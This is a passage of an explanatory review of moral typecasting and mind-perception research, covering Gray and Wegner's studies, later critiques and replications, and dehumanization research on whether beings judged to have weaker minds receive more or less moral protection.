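# Moral typecasting and whether weaker minds are seen as patients deserving protection

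## How people judge other minds, and why two opposite predictions follow

In moral typecasting, the more people see someone as a doer of right or wrong, the less they see that person as someone who can be hurt or helped, and vice versa. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner named the tendency and reported seven studies of it in *Moral Typecasting* (2009). Their finding bears on the older question of whether a mind protects or discounts another mind it judges to be weaker. People do both. Adults will go to great lengths for an infant, whose mind can do very little, but many of them also eat chicken. The question now also arises with a machine as the stronger mind and humans as the weaker ones, but nearly all the evidence is about how people judge other people, animals and a few more unusual beings.

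### Agents and patients

Gray and Wegner use theft to introduce a distinction that philosophers already knew in Aristotle's time. The thief is the moral agent, who does right or wrong and so can earn blame or praise. The owner is the moral patient, to whom someone does right or wrong. Theft requires both, because an object that nobody took is lost rather than stolen, and someone who takes an object without harming anyone has merely acquired it. In their other example, the moral weight of firing a rifle changes with the patient, depending on whether the gun points at a tin can, a duck, a kitten or a schoolyard.

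Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients, since they can steal and be stolen from. But a being can have one capacity without the other, and both come in degrees. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) treats a puppy as only a patient, since people try to keep it from harm and do not blame it for injustice. A corporation has roughly the opposite profile, with responsibility and few rights.

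Philosophers have disagreed about which mental capacities make a being a moral patient. In *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, Gray and Schein (2012) recount that Kant made rationality a condition of having moral rights, while Bentham thought the capacity to suffer was what mattered. They also describe a common assumption behind much of this debate, that minds lie on a single ladder from rocks up to human adults, and that moral standing (the degree to which a being's interests deserve protection for its own sake) rises with each rung. These are claims about what beings deserve, and psychologists can test the separate question of whether ordinary people think this way.

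### The 2007 mind survey

Two years before the typecasting paper, the same two psychologists and Heather Gray published *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page report on how people compare minds. They showed visitors to a website thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. Three were animals (a frog, a family dog and a wild chimpanzee). The other three were a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

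For each survey, a respondent chose one question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, and answered it for all 78 pairs of the thirteen characters. The five-point scale ran from "much more" for one character, through "both equally", to "much more" for the other. Eighteen questions concerned mental capacities, and six concerned the respondent's own attitudes to the characters, such as which one to save from destruction. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, about a hundred for each question.

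The sample was not representative. According to Gray and colleagues' supplement, participants came through links on psychology websites; 64% were female, 78% were white and 70% were Christian, and their average age was 30. Gray and colleagues also split the sample nine ways, including by gender, age and religious belief, and compared how the groups placed each character. Of 234 such comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about twelve. Religious respondents saw more agency in God and less in several earthly characters, but the broad pattern was similar across groups.

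The researchers calculated each character's average score on each capacity. They then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters, using factor analysis, a method that replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation. The researchers called one of them experience, the perceived capacity to feel, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. They called the other agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself, which included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

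According to Gray and Wegner's later paper, adults were rated high on both agency and experience, and the infant and the animals were rated as having experience without much agency. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state were rated as having some experience and little agency, the dead woman as having neither, and God and the robot as having agency but little experience. The robot's agency was only moderate. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, place its agency between that of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, and its experience at about the same level as the dead woman's.

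The study also tested how agency and experience relate to moral judgments. One question asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the thirteen characters, the answers correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Another question asked which character respondents would find it more painful to harm if they were forced to harm one. Those answers correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. For both questions, the difference between the two correlations was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that agency goes with moral agency and responsibility, and experience with moral patiency and "rights and privileges".

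Gray and Schein report the 0.85 as a correlation with judgments of "moral rights", which goes somewhat beyond the survey question. Respondents said whom it would pain them to hurt. They said nothing about rights, and a person can hate the thought of hurting a kitten without having an opinion on what it is owed. One of the seven agency items was the capacity to tell right from wrong and try to do the right thing, so some link between agency and deserved punishment was close to guaranteed.

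The remaining four attitudes get less attention in later work. Liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy and believing that it has a soul all correlated with both dimensions, at values from 0.38 to 0.72. Gray and colleagues wrote that characters became more highly valued from no mind to adult human mind. So although people in the survey judged minds on two dimensions, they valued characters roughly as a single scale of mind would suggest.

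### Turning the axes

Typecasting implies that the more people see someone as a moral agent, the less they see them as a moral patient. This seemed to conflict with Gray and Wegner's own earlier survey, which had produced two uncorrelated dimensions. They replied that the analysis had shown only that people can separate the two qualities, and they suggested another way to represent the same result.

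Put the thirteen characters on a sheet of paper, with agency along one edge and experience along the other. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and leave the characters where they are. One new axis runs from the corner with no mind at all to the corner with a full adult mind. The other crosses it, from beings with agency and little feeling to beings with feeling and little agency. Gray and Wegner give this in words only. In symbols it comes to:

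general mind = (agency + experience) / √2

patient-versus-agent = (experience − agency) / √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the distances between characters unchanged. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented for illustration.

| Being | Agency | Experience | General mind | Patient-versus-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Infant | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Frog | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

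The infant's agency (0.20) and experience (0.80) add up to 1.00, and dividing by √2 gives a general mind score of 0.71. Experience exceeds agency by 0.60, and dividing that by √2 gives a second score of 0.42. Swapping the infant's agency and experience describes something like a capable robot that feels little. Its general mind score is still 0.71, but its second score is −0.42, so a scale that measured only general mind would rate the infant and the robot the same.

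Both pairs of axes describe the same points, and the data don't require choosing one over the other. Gray and Wegner propose theirs tentatively, with the word "perhaps".

### Doubts about the two dimensions

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, thought the 2007 analysis gave little evidence for more than one dimension. It had reduced the surveys to a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities, which left fewer observations than variables, when the usual advice is to have far more. They also pointed out that, in the published figures, experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%.

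The supplement lists how strongly each capacity goes with each dimension, so anyone can recompute each dimension's share of the variation between characters. Experience and agency, as the paper defines them, each account for a little under half. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the published figures of 88% and 8%, so those figures fit general mind and the patient-versus-agent contrast rather than experience and agency. In this survey, characters differed mostly in how much mind they had overall.

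Later work with more beings found a similar pattern. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022), students rated at least 40 entities, from bacteria and chairs to whales and the United Nations, on every capacity in the study. Across four studies, one dimension explained between 80% and 85% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that people perceive mind along a single dimension. But the four studies used only eleven capacities in total, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer list might change the result. An analysis like this could also easily miss a contrast that explains 8% of the variation, even if that contrast affects whom people are willing to hurt.

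Other researchers have found more dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, repeated the 2007 survey with its original method and got the same two dimensions. But they argued that this method shows how people compare beings with one another, which need not be how people divide up mental life. So they asked participants to rate a being, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The capacities fell into three groups, which were body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (guilt, pride, telling right from wrong) and mind (memory, seeing, working toward a goal). The agency items from the 2007 survey were split between two of these groups, with self-restraint in heart and memory in mind.

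Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, similarly objected that agency lumps planning and self-control together with recognizing emotions. He also noticed that several capacities in the middle of the 2007 list relate about equally to both dimensions. Consciousness, for example, correlates at 0.71 with experience and 0.69 with agency. His own studies found three dimensions and sometimes five.

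Agency and experience can still be used to compare whole beings, as the question about weaker minds requires. But "weaker" is imprecise, because a being can be poor at planning and good at self-restraint, and a single agency score would not show that difference.

### Three views of the weaker mind

The rotated axes show why two opposite predictions are possible. On the mental-status view, people give less moral standing to a being they judge to have less mind. Treatment should then follow the first number, with the adult (1.27) ahead of the infant (0.71) and the infant ahead of the frog (0.32). On the typecasting view, lower agency makes a being look more vulnerable and more deserving of protection. Treatment should then follow the second number, and the order becomes infant (0.42), frog (0.11), adult (0). On the conditional view, experience, harmlessness, need and closeness determine who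 gets protection, and low agency does not.

Moral typecasting and research on dehumanization, the denial of mental or human qualities to others, make competing predictions about how much agency people see in those who do harm. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) therefore tested them against each other in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*.

On its own, the patient-versus-agent contrast ranks the frog above the adult, which hardly anyone would accept. General mind on its own doesn't easily explain how fiercely people protect infants. The 2007 correlations allow a rough comparison of the two. Because agency and experience scores were uncorrelated, the rotation formulas also apply to the correlations. Reluctance to harm therefore correlates more strongly with general mind, at (0.85 + 0.26)/√2, or about 0.78, than with the patient-versus-agent contrast, at (0.85 − 0.26)/√2, or about 0.42.

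The typecasting view has a further problem, because that 0.42 comes entirely from experience. If low agency itself drew protection, agency should correlate negatively with reluctance to harm. The survey found a positive correlation of 0.26, although with only thirteen characters this is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Ladak and colleagues found something similar with more direct questions. They had 975 Americans rate 26 entities, including fourteen AI systems, and measured moral patiency by asking how wrong it would be to harm each one and how much moral concern it deserved. Among the AI systems, perceived experience and perceived agency both went with more moral patiency, but the effect of experience was over twice as large. The adult human had the highest moral patiency rating of all 26 entities, at 95 out of 100, which was higher than the toddler's.

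Typecasting is primarily a claim about moral roles, so none of this refutes it. Frogs, infants and gods differ in many ways at once, so Gray and Wegner went on to run experiments that varied the age, abilities or deeds of the people being judged.

The same confound also leaves the conditional view possible. The survey described the frog as a medium-sized animal that lives in ponds and slow streams, but it introduced the dog as Charlie, a three-year-old and "a beloved member of the Graham family". A respondent who would rather hurt the frog than the dog may have been thinking of Charlie's capacity for pain or of the family's attachment to Charlie.

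## The typecasting view: those who are blamed less are seen as easier to hurt

Gray and Wegner derived typecasting from the structure of a moral act. Some relationships are symmetrical, so if A belongs with B, B belongs with A. Others run one way, as when A dominates B. Stealing, hurting and rescuing run one way because one person acts and another feels the effects. They call this pairing the moral dyad and argue that within it a person can be the agent or the patient but not both. They allow that people sometimes harm or help themselves, but don't consider this typical.

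The argument so far is nearly a matter of definition. The psychological claim is that people extend the role from the act to the person. A man who robs someone on Monday can be burgled on Tuesday, and he would presumably mind it as much as anyone else. Gray and Wegner predicted that observers would still be slow to see him as a victim, because they had already cast him as an agent. Their examples include Tiny Tim, the disabled child in *A Christmas Carol*, whom readers can hardly imagine as responsible for anything, and Hitler and Gandhi, whom people struggle to picture as vulnerable or in need of help.

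They predicted that people would see agents as feeling less pain and pleasure, and patients as deserving less blame and praise. They also predicted that people would fill in the missing half of an agent-patient pair, so an ordinary man would look more like an agent next to a victim and more like a patient next to a hero. Both predictions should hold for good and evil people alike, so saints and murderers should both seem hard to hurt.

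Typecasting leads people to protect weaker minds only if they hold a less able being less responsible for what it does, see it as more sensitive or easier to hurt as a result, and protect it more for that reason. Gray and Wegner's studies bear on all three steps, but they provide good evidence about responsibility and only limited evidence about protection.

### Children, disability and famous names

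Gray and Wegner gave short questionnaires to people on and around a university campus, in shopping centers and at train stations. In Study 1a, 69 people saw pictures of Sam and Roger, each of whom was either 5 or 25 years old. In the scenario, Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table, and a shard cut Roger's leg. Participants rated how responsible Sam was, how intentional his behavior was and how much pain Roger felt, all on seven-point scales. They rated Sam as less responsible and his behavior as less intentional when he was a child than when he was an adult. They also thought Roger felt more pain when he was a child.

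Klein and colleagues repeated this study with about 8,000 people in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a project in which many laboratories re-ran published studies. The effect size for responsibility was d = 0.95, compared with 0.80 for Gray and Wegner. (The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.) Klein and colleagues also asked the other two questions, but they had picked responsibility as their main test, so summaries of the replication tend to give only that number.

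| Judgment | Original: adult / child | Original d | Replication: adult / child | Replication d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the one who did the harm | 5.29 / 3.86 | 0.80 | 5.41 / 3.77 | 0.95 |
| Intention of the one who did the harm | 4.05 / 3.07 | 0.53 | 3.62 / 2.73 | 0.50 |
| Pain of the victim | 4.63 / 5.76 | 0.85 | 4.66 / 5.44 | 0.62 |

Both parts of the finding held up, although the difference in pain shrank. This is unsurprising, since Gray and Wegner themselves say it makes complete sense for people to see children as more vulnerable to pain.

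The replication doesn't show whether one judgment produces the other. People have separate reasons for thinking that a small child doesn't foresee broken glass and that a cut hurts him more. Klein and colleagues describe a design in which either a man hurts a baby or a baby hurts a man. The ratings of responsibility and pain therefore concern different people in the story, and participants didn't have to trade one off against the other.

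Study 1b comes closest to the question of weaker minds. Sixty participants each read about one of two men. Matthew had a severe intellectual disability and the mental functioning of an eight-year-old, though with training he could learn even complex tasks. Chris was in his twenties, had many happy and sad memories, and was fairly satisfied with his life. In both versions, the man then did two bad things on a mafia boss's orders (killing a man and stealing a painting) and two good things on a police sergeant's orders (defusing a bomb and rescuing hostages).

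Participants rated how responsible the man was for each act, how intentionally he had acted, and how far they agreed that he "can experience pain" and "can experience pleasure". For feeling, Matthew averaged 5.83 on the seven-point scale and Chris 4.28. For responsibility and intention, Matthew averaged 4.25 and Chris 5.54. Both differences were about one standard deviation, which is large. The results did not depend on whether the acts were good or bad, or whether the feeling was pain or pleasure.

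Typecasting predicts this pattern, which conflicts with the idea that people see a less able mind as having less of every mental capacity. But the average answer for Chris was barely above the midpoint of the scale, which is odd because everyone knows that a healthy man in his twenties can feel pain. Participants can't have been reporting a literal belief about his capacities. They may have been judging how intensely he feels things, or how much his feelings matter in a story about bombs and hostages. These two readings have different implications for whether anyone would protect him.

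The descriptions also differ in more than ability. Chris is content with his life, and Matthew's description includes nothing similar. A reader may think a contented man needs less concern from others, whatever his intelligence.

Study 2 extended the comparison to people with more moral agency than the average adult. Gray and Wegner had 38 participants imagine fourteen people stepping barefoot on a piece of glass hidden in a carpet. Three were admired figures (Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and Martin Luther King Jr.) and three were villains (Osama bin Laden, Hitler and the serial killer Ted Bundy). The others were an orphan, a victim of date rape, a man with Down's syndrome and five people chosen as neutral, among them Britney Spears and a network administrator.

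Participants pointed to a face on a pain chart to show how much pain each person would feel, and they rated how much blame or praise each deserved for their actions in life. Gray and Wegner measured moral agency as the distance of that second rating from neutral. On a scale from 1 (extreme blame) to 7 (extreme praise), Hitler at 1 and Mother Teresa at 7 would both score 3.

Across the fourteen people, moral agency and pain correlated at −0.67. The correlation was −0.64 without the villains and −0.66 without the admired figures, so neither group alone produced it. In a second version, participants judged how long each person could hold a hand in ice water, and the correlation was −0.78. With only fourteen data points, the 95% confidence interval around −0.67 is wide, running from about −0.22 to −0.89.

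Some of these answers also have more ordinary explanations. The Dalai Lama is a monk, and Mother Teresa chose to live in poverty. Someone who never thought about agents and patients might well expect both of them to bear a cut foot calmly.

### Two men who differ in one respect

To test for causes, Gray and Wegner invented two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who were alike except in one respect. Participants rated which man felt more, or deserved more, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Michael") to 7 ("Definitely Jeffrey"), with "Can't decide" at 4. An average rating could therefore differ from the midpoint by at most 3 points.

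| Study | Participants | What sets Jeffrey apart | Question | Average shift from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 78 | He is genetically less sensitive to pain | Who is more responsible for a car they stole together? | 0.41 toward Jeffrey |
| 3b | 50 | He leads a walkout against a boss who is scrapping green policies | Who feels more pain from spilled coffee? | 0.84 toward Michael |
| 3c | 42 | He leads a switch to polluting policies and fires a dissenter | Who feels more pain from spilled coffee? | 0.36 toward Michael |
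| 5 | 101 | He gets Michael fired by hiding cocaine in his desk | Who deserves more blame for short-changing a waitress? | 0.24 toward Jeffrey |
| 5 | 101 | He gets Michael fired by hiding cocaine in his desk | Who feels more pain from scraped hands? | 0.27 toward Michael |

The directions of the Study 5 results given here follow Gray and Wegner's text. The averages they print (3.76 for blame and 4.27 for pain) would indicate the wrong man on the scale as they describe it, so the ends of the scale were presumably reversed in that study.

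The most striking result comes from Study 3a, in which people blamed the man who was less sensitive to pain slightly more for a stolen car, although sensitivity to pain has no obvious bearing on who is to blame. Study 5 tested whether the effect persists. After Jeffrey framed him, Michael short-changed a waitress just as Jeffrey did, and people still judged Michael less harshly. Gray and Wegner conclude from such results that a person who wants to deflect blame would do well to appear as a victim.

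Study 3c also helps to rule out the just-world hypothesis, a rival explanation which holds that people like to think everyone gets what they deserve. Someone who thinks this way should expect the coffee to hurt the worse man more, but participants thought it hurt him less.

These shifts are small, though, ranging from about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. Two of the three results about villains and pain only just reach statistical significance, with t values of 2.10 in Study 3c and 2.16 in Study 5, where roughly 2.0 was needed. The format also encourages participants to rely on whatever information they are given. If they know only one difference between two men and have to guess which of them minded the coffee more, they will probably base the guess on that difference.

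A related worry is that a man who defies a new chief executive or fires a dissenter sounds tough, and tough people seem to mind coffee burns less. Gray and Wegner tried to rule out this explanation in two further studies (4a and 4b) that compared moral agency with power and determination in general, and they concluded that only moral agency mattered.

Even if the causal tests are right, they don't show whether weaker minds seem more sensitive. Michael and Jeffrey are both employable adults of ordinary ability. In Studies 3b and 3c, raising Jeffrey's moral agency above the ordinary level made him seem less sensitive. Nobody tested whether a man would seem more sensitive if his moral agency were lowered below that level by reducing only his ability. Study 1b comes closest, but its two descriptions differed in several ways at once.

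Study 6 tested the prediction that when people see one member of a pair as a moral agent, they see the other as a patient, and vice versa. All 76 participants read about David, a high school science teacher on a long train journey. Some read that he shared his compartment with Alex, a decorated Red Cross pilot who had flown supplies into war zones. For the others, Alex was an eleven-year-old on his way to an orphanage, scared and alone. In the story, terrorists board the train and torture everyone, and the passengers eventually overpower them. Participants used four-point scales to rate how much torture David and Alex could each withstand and how responsible each was for the revolt.

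David was the same man in both versions, but people gave him more credit for the revolt when he sat next to the orphan (2.46) than next to the pilot (2.07). They also thought he was more sensitive to pain when he sat next to the pilot (2.07) than next to the orphan (1.54). Gray and Wegner call this a moral contrast effect and compare it to other contrasts in perception.

That comparison rather weakens the case for the dyad. A teacher may look brave beside a frightened boy for the same reason that a man of average height looks tall beside a child, which takes no theory of morality to explain. A very tough companion with no moral role, such as a champion weightlifter, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

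### Who gets the pain

Study 7 is the only one in which participants decided what would happen to anyone. Gray and Wegner introduce it with the example of a man and a child who walk into an ice cream parlor with only enough left for one cone. Most people would give the cone to the child, who will enjoy it more. If the ice cream tasted awful, by the same reasoning they would give it to the man.

In the study, 82 people imagined a drug called Salinex. About half imagined that it caused a few minutes of pain, and the rest that it caused a few minutes of pleasure, with no lasting effects. One tablet had a slight effect and four had an intense one. Participants divided three tablets between the two people in each of the 21 possible pairs from a group of seven: the Dalai Lama, Mother Teresa, a high school teacher, a radiology technician, an orphan, a victim of date rape and Ted Bundy.

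Bundy got the most pain, followed by the two saintly figures, then the teacher and the technician, and then the orphan and the rape victim. The order for pleasure was the reverse. All the differences between groups were statistically significant. The difference between the saintly figures and the ordinary people was much larger for pleasure, where group membership explained 57% of the relevant variation, than for pain, where it explained 15%. One participant reasoned that someone who had achieved as much as the Dalai Lama could cope with the pain.

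People may have spared the patients only to keep total pain low, since someone who cared about everybody equally would have made the same choices. Suppose a tablet causes 3 units of pain in the orphan and 2 in the teacher. Giving all three tablets to the orphan produces 9 units of pain, and giving them to the teacher produces 6. Anyone who wants as little total pain as possible will spare the orphan, even if they think the orphan's pain matters no more than the teacher's.

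The general point is easier to see in symbols. Let s be the pain that one tablet causes a person, w the weight that the participant gives to each unit of that person's pain, and x the number of tablets that the person gets. A participant who wants to keep the weighted pain low will choose the x values that make this sum as small as possible:

w₁s₁x₁ + w₂s₂x₂, where x₁ + x₂ = 3

Only the products w₁s₁ and w₂s₂ affect the choice. If people spare the orphan, they may believe that he feels more (a higher s) or they may care more about what he feels (a higher w). Typecasting is a theory about s, while moral standing is closer to w, and people's choices about the tablets can't separate the two. The pleasure version has the same problem, because either a higher s or a higher w would lead people to give the orphan more pleasure.

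The saints are the most informative cases because hardly anyone thinks that Mother Teresa's suffering counts for less than a technician's. If people gave her more of the pain, they probably thought she would feel it less, though they may also have thought she would volunteer. Bundy's case is far less informative, because people had every reason to want him punished. Participants may have given less pain to the orphan and the rape victim to make up for what the two had already been through, which would reflect concern for fairness rather than beliefs about sensitivity.

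The instructions also reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others, which is close to telling them what to base the decision on. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that they designed the study to highlight sensitivity, and that it remains to be seen how much people rely on it spontaneously.

A cleaner test of protection would be to tell participants that the tablet hurts both people equally and then see whom they spare. Another would be to give participants a reason not to spare the orphan, for instance by having the tablets hurt the teacher twice as much. Gray and Wegner did neither, so Study 7 shows that people consider how sensitive others seem when they hand out pain, but it does not show whether they give patients any further protection.

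If sensitivity alone determines who is protected, a weaker mind is protected only as long as people believe that it feels a lot. People who spare the orphan for this reason would give the tablets to a frog if they thought that frogs feel less. The rape victim in Study 7 is an adult with, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary mind, and she became a patient because of something that had happened to her.

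Other research offers some evidence that people who see more feeling in others are less willing to harm them. In their 2012 paper on mind perception and morality, Gray and colleagues describe a survey in which people who scored higher on a self-report measure of psychopathy saw less capacity to feel in adults, children and animals. Psychopaths are also more willing to harm all three. People with more autistic traits saw less agency in adults but just as much capacity to feel. These are correlations, and people who like hurting others may find it convenient to think their victims feel little, but the findings fit the idea that perceiving feeling in others holds people back from harming them.

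### Arico's objections and the missing replication

In *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012), the philosopher Adam Arico argued that defining morality in terms of dyads is far too narrow to cover all of morality, or even all of moral psychology. He also argued that the experiments fail to show that people treat the two roles as mutually exclusive, or that seeing someone in one role makes people see them less in the other. He thought the differences that did appear probably came from confounding features of the characters in the stories.

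The complaint that the dyad is too narrow matters less here than it does for a general theory of morality. The question about weaker minds is about victims, and typecasting could be correct for those cases even if the dyad leaves out much of the rest of morality, perhaps including wrongs that have no victim.

Arico seems to be right about exclusivity, at least if the word is taken strictly. Participants in Study 1b rated Matthew's responsibility at 4.25 out of 7, which is far from none. Gray and Wegner suggest at the end of their own paper that moral agency and moral patiency may be best understood as "two distinct but overlapping dimensions". Their data support a trade-off, in which more of one tends to go with somewhat less of the other, and that is enough for the typecasting view of weaker minds.

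The objection about confounds is the serious one. It applies most clearly to Studies 1b and 2, where the characters differ in contentment, fame, religious discipline and much else. It is weaker against Studies 3a to 3c, where Michael and Jeffrey differ in one stated respect, and something about that difference must have affected the answers. But participants can infer several other differences from a single stated one, as the case of the tough employee shows, so these studies don't rule out confounds either.

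Gray and Wegner acknowledge limits to their studies. Most of the studies asked people to compare two characters side by side, partly because pretests had shown that some effects were harder to detect otherwise. In ordinary life people mostly meet one person at a time, so typecasting may have weaker effects there than on a questionnaire. All the choices were hypothetical, and nearly all the studies' measures were of judgments rather than behavior.

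They also worried about demand effects, in which participants work out what the experimenter hopes to find and supply it. They answer that no one would feel pressure to report that Mother Teresa should suffer for her goodness, and add that some participants laughed nervously as they gave her the tablets but gave them anyway. This is a fair reply for the saints, but it doesn't cover the children or the man with a disability, where the expected answer is also the obvious one.

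At least one team planned a full replication, which would settle some of this. In *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, Qinyu Xiao, a student at the University of Hong Kong supervised by Gilad Feldman, outlined direct replications of several of the studies and one extension. Xiao's poster *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect* gives three reasons for the replication: the original samples were too small to detect effects reliably, most measures consisted of a single rating, and Gray and Wegner had not fully tested their claim that good and evil work the same way. Xiao also wanted to test whether typecasting extends from individuals to groups.

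The plan was for a registered report, in which a journal reviews the design and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers collect any data. Xiao's abstract therefore has blanks for the sample size and results, and no completed version seems to have appeared. An online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an organization that promotes open research, lists one replication of Gray and Wegner, *Many Labs 2*. So only the paper's comparison of a child with an adult has a large independent replication behind it. The results about saints, villains, disability and pain tablets rest on the original samples, the largest of which had about a hundred people.

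### From suffering patients to vulnerable ones

The theory behind typecasting has changed since 2009, partly in response to criticism like Arico's. In 2012 Gray and colleagues described the dyad as a cognitive template, a rough mental picture of an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers. They argued that people understand every wrong by comparing it with this picture. A wrong need not match the picture exactly, just as most people picture a dog as furry but still recognize a hairless one.

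Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, concede that the theory's earlier claims "outpaced the evidence", as several commentators had pointed out. In their revised version, an act seems immoral to the extent that it breaks a norm, provokes negative feelings and appears harmful. They define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, and they treat it as a matter of degree. In their example, people who read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried, immediately judge that he did something wrong, even though the verb is made up and they have no idea what he did.

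Schein and Gray's revision responds to the criticism that the theory is too narrow by defining harm as what people perceive to be harmful. Critics often cite acts that seem to have no victim, such as incest between consenting adults. Schein and Gray reply that researchers have assumed these acts are harmless, while participants see considerable harm in them. They also count future generations and the environment as possible patients, and spiritual defilement as a possible harm.

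A post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology questions whether a theory that reduces so many moral concerns to harm is too good to be true. The worry is reasonable, because if harm is whatever anyone perceives as harmful, the theory will be hard to refute. Gray still defends much the same position. In *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Pratt (2025) review work from philosophy, anthropology and psychology and argue that people everywhere construct harm from intention, causation and suffering, and that their culture affects what they count as harmful.

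Two of these changes matter for weaker minds. In 2012 the patient was someone who suffers, but by 2018 it was someone or something that is vulnerable. A forest can be vulnerable without feeling anything. If people give moral protection to whatever seems vulnerable, a being might be protected without having much experience, as the mind survey defines it.

The other change is that Schein and Gray hold that seeing harm makes an act seem wrong, and that judging an act wrong also makes people see harm in it. They call this second process dyadic completion, and think the two reinforce each other over time. That makes it harder to interpret a finding that people see a group as vulnerable. People may want to protect the group because it looks vulnerable, or it may look vulnerable to them because they already think mistreating it is wrong.

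In the 2026 journal article *Moral Disagreement across Politics*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, including Gray, start from the premise that everyone cares about protecting the vulnerable. They argue that American liberals and conservatives disagree because they make different assumptions of vulnerability, meaning beliefs about who is especially likely to suffer harm or mistreatment. They grouped possible victims into four categories: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine.

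People's answers helped predict their views on abortion, immigration, policing and other disputes, as well as their implicit attitudes and charitable behavior. Womick and colleagues also report changing people's moral judgments by experimentally changing how vulnerable a target seemed. This is better evidence than Study 7 that seeing someone as vulnerable leads to moral concern. All the participants lived in the United States, and most of the samples were not nationally representative.

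According to Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, liberals and conservatives both see marginalized groups and the environment as most at risk, but they disagree about how much more vulnerable these are than everyone else. Womick and colleagues found that liberals tend to divide the world into the very vulnerable and the very invulnerable, while conservatives see all people as similarly easy to harm.

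The liberal pattern looks a lot like typecasting applied to whole groups, while the conservative pattern looks much less like it. If so, typecasting is partly a habit that some people have more than others. Gray and Wegner recruited largely around a university and do not report their participants' politics.

Vulnerability in this research also has little to do with mental ability. Womick and colleagues' example of a disputed victim is the chief executive of a marketing company, who in 2022 posted a photograph of himself crying because he had laid off two employees. Many people online objected because he had done the firing, not because they doubted his intelligence or, presumably, his capacity to feel sad. Marginalized groups seem vulnerable because of how others treat them, and it would be prejudiced to think that they have weaker minds. People may well protect those who look vulnerable,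 but whether a weaker mind is enough to make someone look vulnerable is a separate question.

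## The mental-status view: less mind, less moral standing

The mental-status view predicts that the less mind people see in a being, the less they will protect it, even if it is easily hurt. Much everyday behavior fits this. Most people would save a child before a dog and a dog before a beetle. Learning that the beetle was the most fragile of the three would hardly change the order.

Research on moral standing supports at least part of the view. *Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing* (2015), a review of work by psychologists and philosophers, lists intelligence or autonomy as one of three main drivers of moral standing, along with the capacity to suffer and a being's disposition. *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012) argues from a series of experiments that ordinary people treat agency and experience as independent reasons to give a being moral standing. *When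 Closing the Human Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian and Loughnan, 2012) reports that people generally care more about animals' welfare when they think the animals suffer, or understand things, much as humans do.

The 2007 mind survey also supports the view more than its two separate dimensions suggest, because its factor analysis forced agency and experience to be uncorrelated. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports that a later reanalysis of the same data found a correlation of 0.90 between them. So when respondents saw little agency in a character, they usually saw little experience in it too. Typecasting needs beings that people see as having little agency but a full capacity to suffer, and people may see fewer beings this way than the example of the infant implies.

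### People likened to animals

Research on dehumanization also supports the view. Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006) distinguishes two senses of being human. The first covers qualities that separate humans from animals, such as higher thought, culture, self-control and moral sensibility. The second covers qualities typical of humans, whether or not animals share them, such as emotion and warmth. Someone denied the first set is seen as being like an animal, and someone denied the second as being like an object or a machine. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* points out that the two senses closely resemble agency and experience in the 2007 survey.

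Historically, people likened to animals have been harmed rather than protected, which suggests that low agency does not by itself invite protection. Haslam describes racist comparisons of Africans to apes, and ideologies that likened Jews and Tutsis to vermin before and during the genocides against them. He also cites a 1975 experiment in which participants were particularly harsh toward people stripped of human qualities.

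But these cases don't isolate low agency. In the catalogue of racist images that Haslam reviews, the "savage" lacks reason and self-restraint, but he also has brutish appetites for violence and an unusual tolerance for pain. Writers who denied full humanity to people with cognitive disabilities similarly claimed that they were insensitive to pain and prone to crime. Anyone who believed this saw a dangerous being that felt little, and so had reasons unrelated to intelligence to withhold protection. Gray and Wegner's participants, by contrast, thought that Matthew, the man with an intellectual disability, felt more than the other man.

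Haslam adds that people have sometimes likened ethnic outsiders to children instead, and patronizingly seen the same supposed lack of rationality as innocence. That attitude may not have helped them much, but it is very different from calling them vermin, and people have held both attitudes toward groups they saw as lacking rationality.

### Less agency for those who do harm

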